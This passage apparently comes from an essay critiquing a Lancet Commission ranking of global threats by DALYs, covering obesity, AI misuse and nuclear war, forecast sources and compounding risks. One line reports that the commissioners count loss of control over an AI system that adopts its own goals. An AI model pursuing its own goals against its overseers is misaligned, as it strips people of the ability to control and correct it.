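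A planner would treat these three cases differently. If 133 million deaths were certain, hospitals and relief agencies could prepare for them. They could do little to prepare for a 2 percent chance of losing most of the world's population, and prevention and food reserves would matter more. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick objected in 1981 to multiplying probability by damage.

The single figure also does not show how much of the risk is extinction. The experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55 percent, or about 45 million expected deaths. On that estimate, two-thirds of the Commission's 133 million expected deaths would come from wars that leave survivors. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074 percent, the share would be more than 95 percent.

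### AI, nuclear war and obesity on one scale

The Commission's published estimates put very different threats side by side.

| Threat | Amenable loss by 2100 (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low education | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |
| Collapse of health aid | up to 1.5 |

The estimate for obesity is more than twice that for AI or nuclear conflict, although CNN described the figures for AI and obesity as about the same. Spread over 75 years, 23.1 billion DALYs is about 300 million a year, or roughly two COVID-19 pandemics every three years. People who study existential risk could easily overlook illness on this scale.

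The comparison is still misleading because the table gives a single number for each risk, although the estimate for AI misuse is much more uncertain than the one for obesity. Obesity is already harming people in every country, and doctors can count them. Its future burden might be half or double the estimate, but it will not be zero. The burden of AI misuse will probably be far below 10.4 billion DALYs, but it might be hundreds of billions.

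The evidence for policies also differs between threats. Trials have measured what obesity drugs do. Nobody has tested a policy against AI-made weapons in the same way, so the best future for AI assumes that some policy would work. The commissioners seem aware of such differences, because according to a *Lancet* editorial they do not aim to rank threats, but a table in common units still makes ranking easy.

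The seven figures above sum to about 76 billion DALYs, but that total counts some harm more than once. Low education and inequality cause harm largely through illnesses that also appear elsewhere on the list. Obesity raises blood pressure, and air pollution contributes to the climate figure, but blood pressure and air pollution also have their own entries. The two extinction threats overlap as well. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commissioners discuss autonomous nuclear weapons under AI, and the launch of nuclear weapons by AI under nuclear conflict.

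The entry titled "malicious use" covers more than its title suggests. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, the commissioners include designing biological weapons and attacking hospitals or banks with ransomware, but also losing control of an AI system that adopts its own goals. The attack on Hugging Face therefore arguably fits the entry, though not its title.

### Where the AI probabilities come from

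The Commission gives two sets of odds for AI, one from superforecasters and one from specialists. Anderson traces them to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which the commissioners do not name. They match the tournament's medians, apart from rounding. The last row of the table is a rough calculation that the Commission did not make. It uses 70 DALYs per death and today's population, and assumes that any AI catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of humanity, the minimum the tournament counted as a catastrophe.

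| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.4% | 3% |
| Implied loss (billion DALYs) | 3.3 | 22 |

The Commission's figure of 10.4 billion lies between the two. AI would have come out at about a third of nuclear conflict if the commissioners had relied only on the superforecasters, and almost level with obesity if they had relied only on the specialists. They acknowledge a "wide divergence" among forecasters, but the single figure, which newspapers repeated, doesn't show it.

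These odds were also four years old when the Commission published them. The participants gave them before the release of ChatGPT, and later checks showed that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Anderson contrasts them with a more recent estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. At 10 percent, extinction alone would imply a loss of about 57 billion DALYs, far more than anything in the Commission's table. One researcher's opinion is no better founded than a tournament's forecasts. But AI's position on the list depends almost entirely on whose opinion the compilers choose, while the figure for smoking would hardly change if they chose different experts.

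### Other ways to cut a list

Some researchers assess hazards that someone else has chosen. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND assessed the six that a 2022 American law required: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and emerging technology, which they narrowed to AI. Four of the six are also on the Lancet Commission's list. The other two are the ones the commissioners rejected as too unlikely. RAND's researchers had to assess them anyway, so their readers can see how small the risk is and why. However, researchers who keep to a list fixed by Congress do not look for hazards it leaves out.

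The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction started from a much larger list of 302 hazards, from floods to computer failures, which it had compiled with the International Science Council. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), it reduced them to ten that might grow into a global catastrophe. Under this rule, unlike the Commission's, a hazard that usually does little damage can qualify if it could set off something worse, while smoking and obesity, which do great damage every year, would not.

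Tähtinen, Toivonen and Rashidfarokhi (2024) listed 153 possible crises in *Landscape and Domains of Possible Future Threats from a Societal Point of View*. A list that long is less likely to omit something, but it is nine times as long as the Commission's, so modelling a best and a worst future for every entry would take far more work. The data would not exist for many of the entries.

Horizon scans look for new issues. In *A Horizon Scan of Global Biological Conservation Issues for 2024*, William Sutherland and colleagues narrowed a list of 96 issues that might affect wildlife and ecosystems down to 15. Panel members scored the issues separately, discussed them and scored them again. They favoured issues that few conservationists had noticed, such as new sources of hydrogen fuel. A panel with that rule would pass over nuclear war because everybody knows about it, but might well choose mirror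 life. The Commission's data rule has nearly the opposite effect, because there is rarely good data on a hazard that nobody has noticed.

A hazard may therefore be absent from one of these lists because it is too rare, too new, too familiar, too hard to prevent, or not named in an act of Congress. Only the first reason is evidence that the hazard is unlikely. Compilers could avoid much of the confusion by publishing the candidates they rejected, with the reason for each. The Lancet commissioners have done something close to this for asteroids and mirror life. They also want a regular, independent review of the list, which would allow mirror life to be reconsidered.

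### Cascades and shared weaknesses

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) object to lists of hazards more generally. They argue that scholars of existential risk focus too much on single events that could end humanity. Harm also depends on vulnerability (the weaknesses that let an event do damage) and exposure (who and what is in its way). A society with enough weaknesses could collapse after a shock that no one would list as an existential risk, or after several moderate shocks.

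An example with invented numbers shows how much a list might miss. Suppose two disasters each have a 10 percent chance of happening this century. Either alone has a 1 percent chance of causing permanent collapse, but the two together have a 30 percent chance. Specialists who study them separately would report a total risk of 0.2 percent. If the disasters are independent, the true figure is

(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.0048

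or about 0.5 percent. If one disaster raises the chance of the other from 10 to 40 percent, the total is about 1.35 percent, nearly seven times the specialists' figure.

The Lancet commissioners call their 17 threats interconnected, and some, such as income inequality, low education and cuts to health aid, are weaknesses rather than events: they leave people less able to survive other threats. Sub-Saharan Africa would bear about 70 percent of the avoidable harm from a collapse of health aid, and its women and children also have the most to lose from poor education. A pandemic that reached the region after aid collapsed would presumably kill more people than one would expect from the separate entries. But the commissioners estimated each threat separately, and they admit that warming will worsen other threats, such as migration, in ways their figures omit.

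Their list also shows that cataloguing weaknesses alongside hazards counts some deaths twice. Inequality kills people through heart disease, infections and alcohol, so its 13.8 billion DALYs overlap with the figures for other threats. But a catalogue that leaves weaknesses out will miss cascades.

Defenders of separate entries reply that a list of how every threat affects every other would be useless. Governments assign each hazard to a department, and each hazard has its own experts and remedies. There are also too many combinations for anyone to estimate them all, and most would be uninteresting. Seventeen threats form 136 pairs and 680 groups of three, and the UN's 302 hazards form 45,451 pairs.

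This reply justifies listing causes separately, but not estimating them as though nothing else could go wrong. Compilers could avoid studying every pair of threats by choosing a few systems that many disasters would damage, such as food trade, electricity and hospitals, and asking how each threat would affect them. Seventeen threats and five systems would make 85 questions, most of them easy. The British register's eight linked scenarios are a smaller attempt at the same thing, as is the American rule that nuclear plants must prepare for a loss of power whatever its cause.

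The Commission's first recommendation, to build health systems that can deal with many kinds of threat, fits this approach better than its DALY measure does. Each DALY figure shows the benefit of acting on one threat, so a precaution that helps with several has no figure. Food reserves, for instance, would save lives after a nuclear war, a super-eruption or an asteroid impact. Someone who valued them using the Commission's list would count only the lives saved after a nuclear war, because the screening had removed the other two threats.
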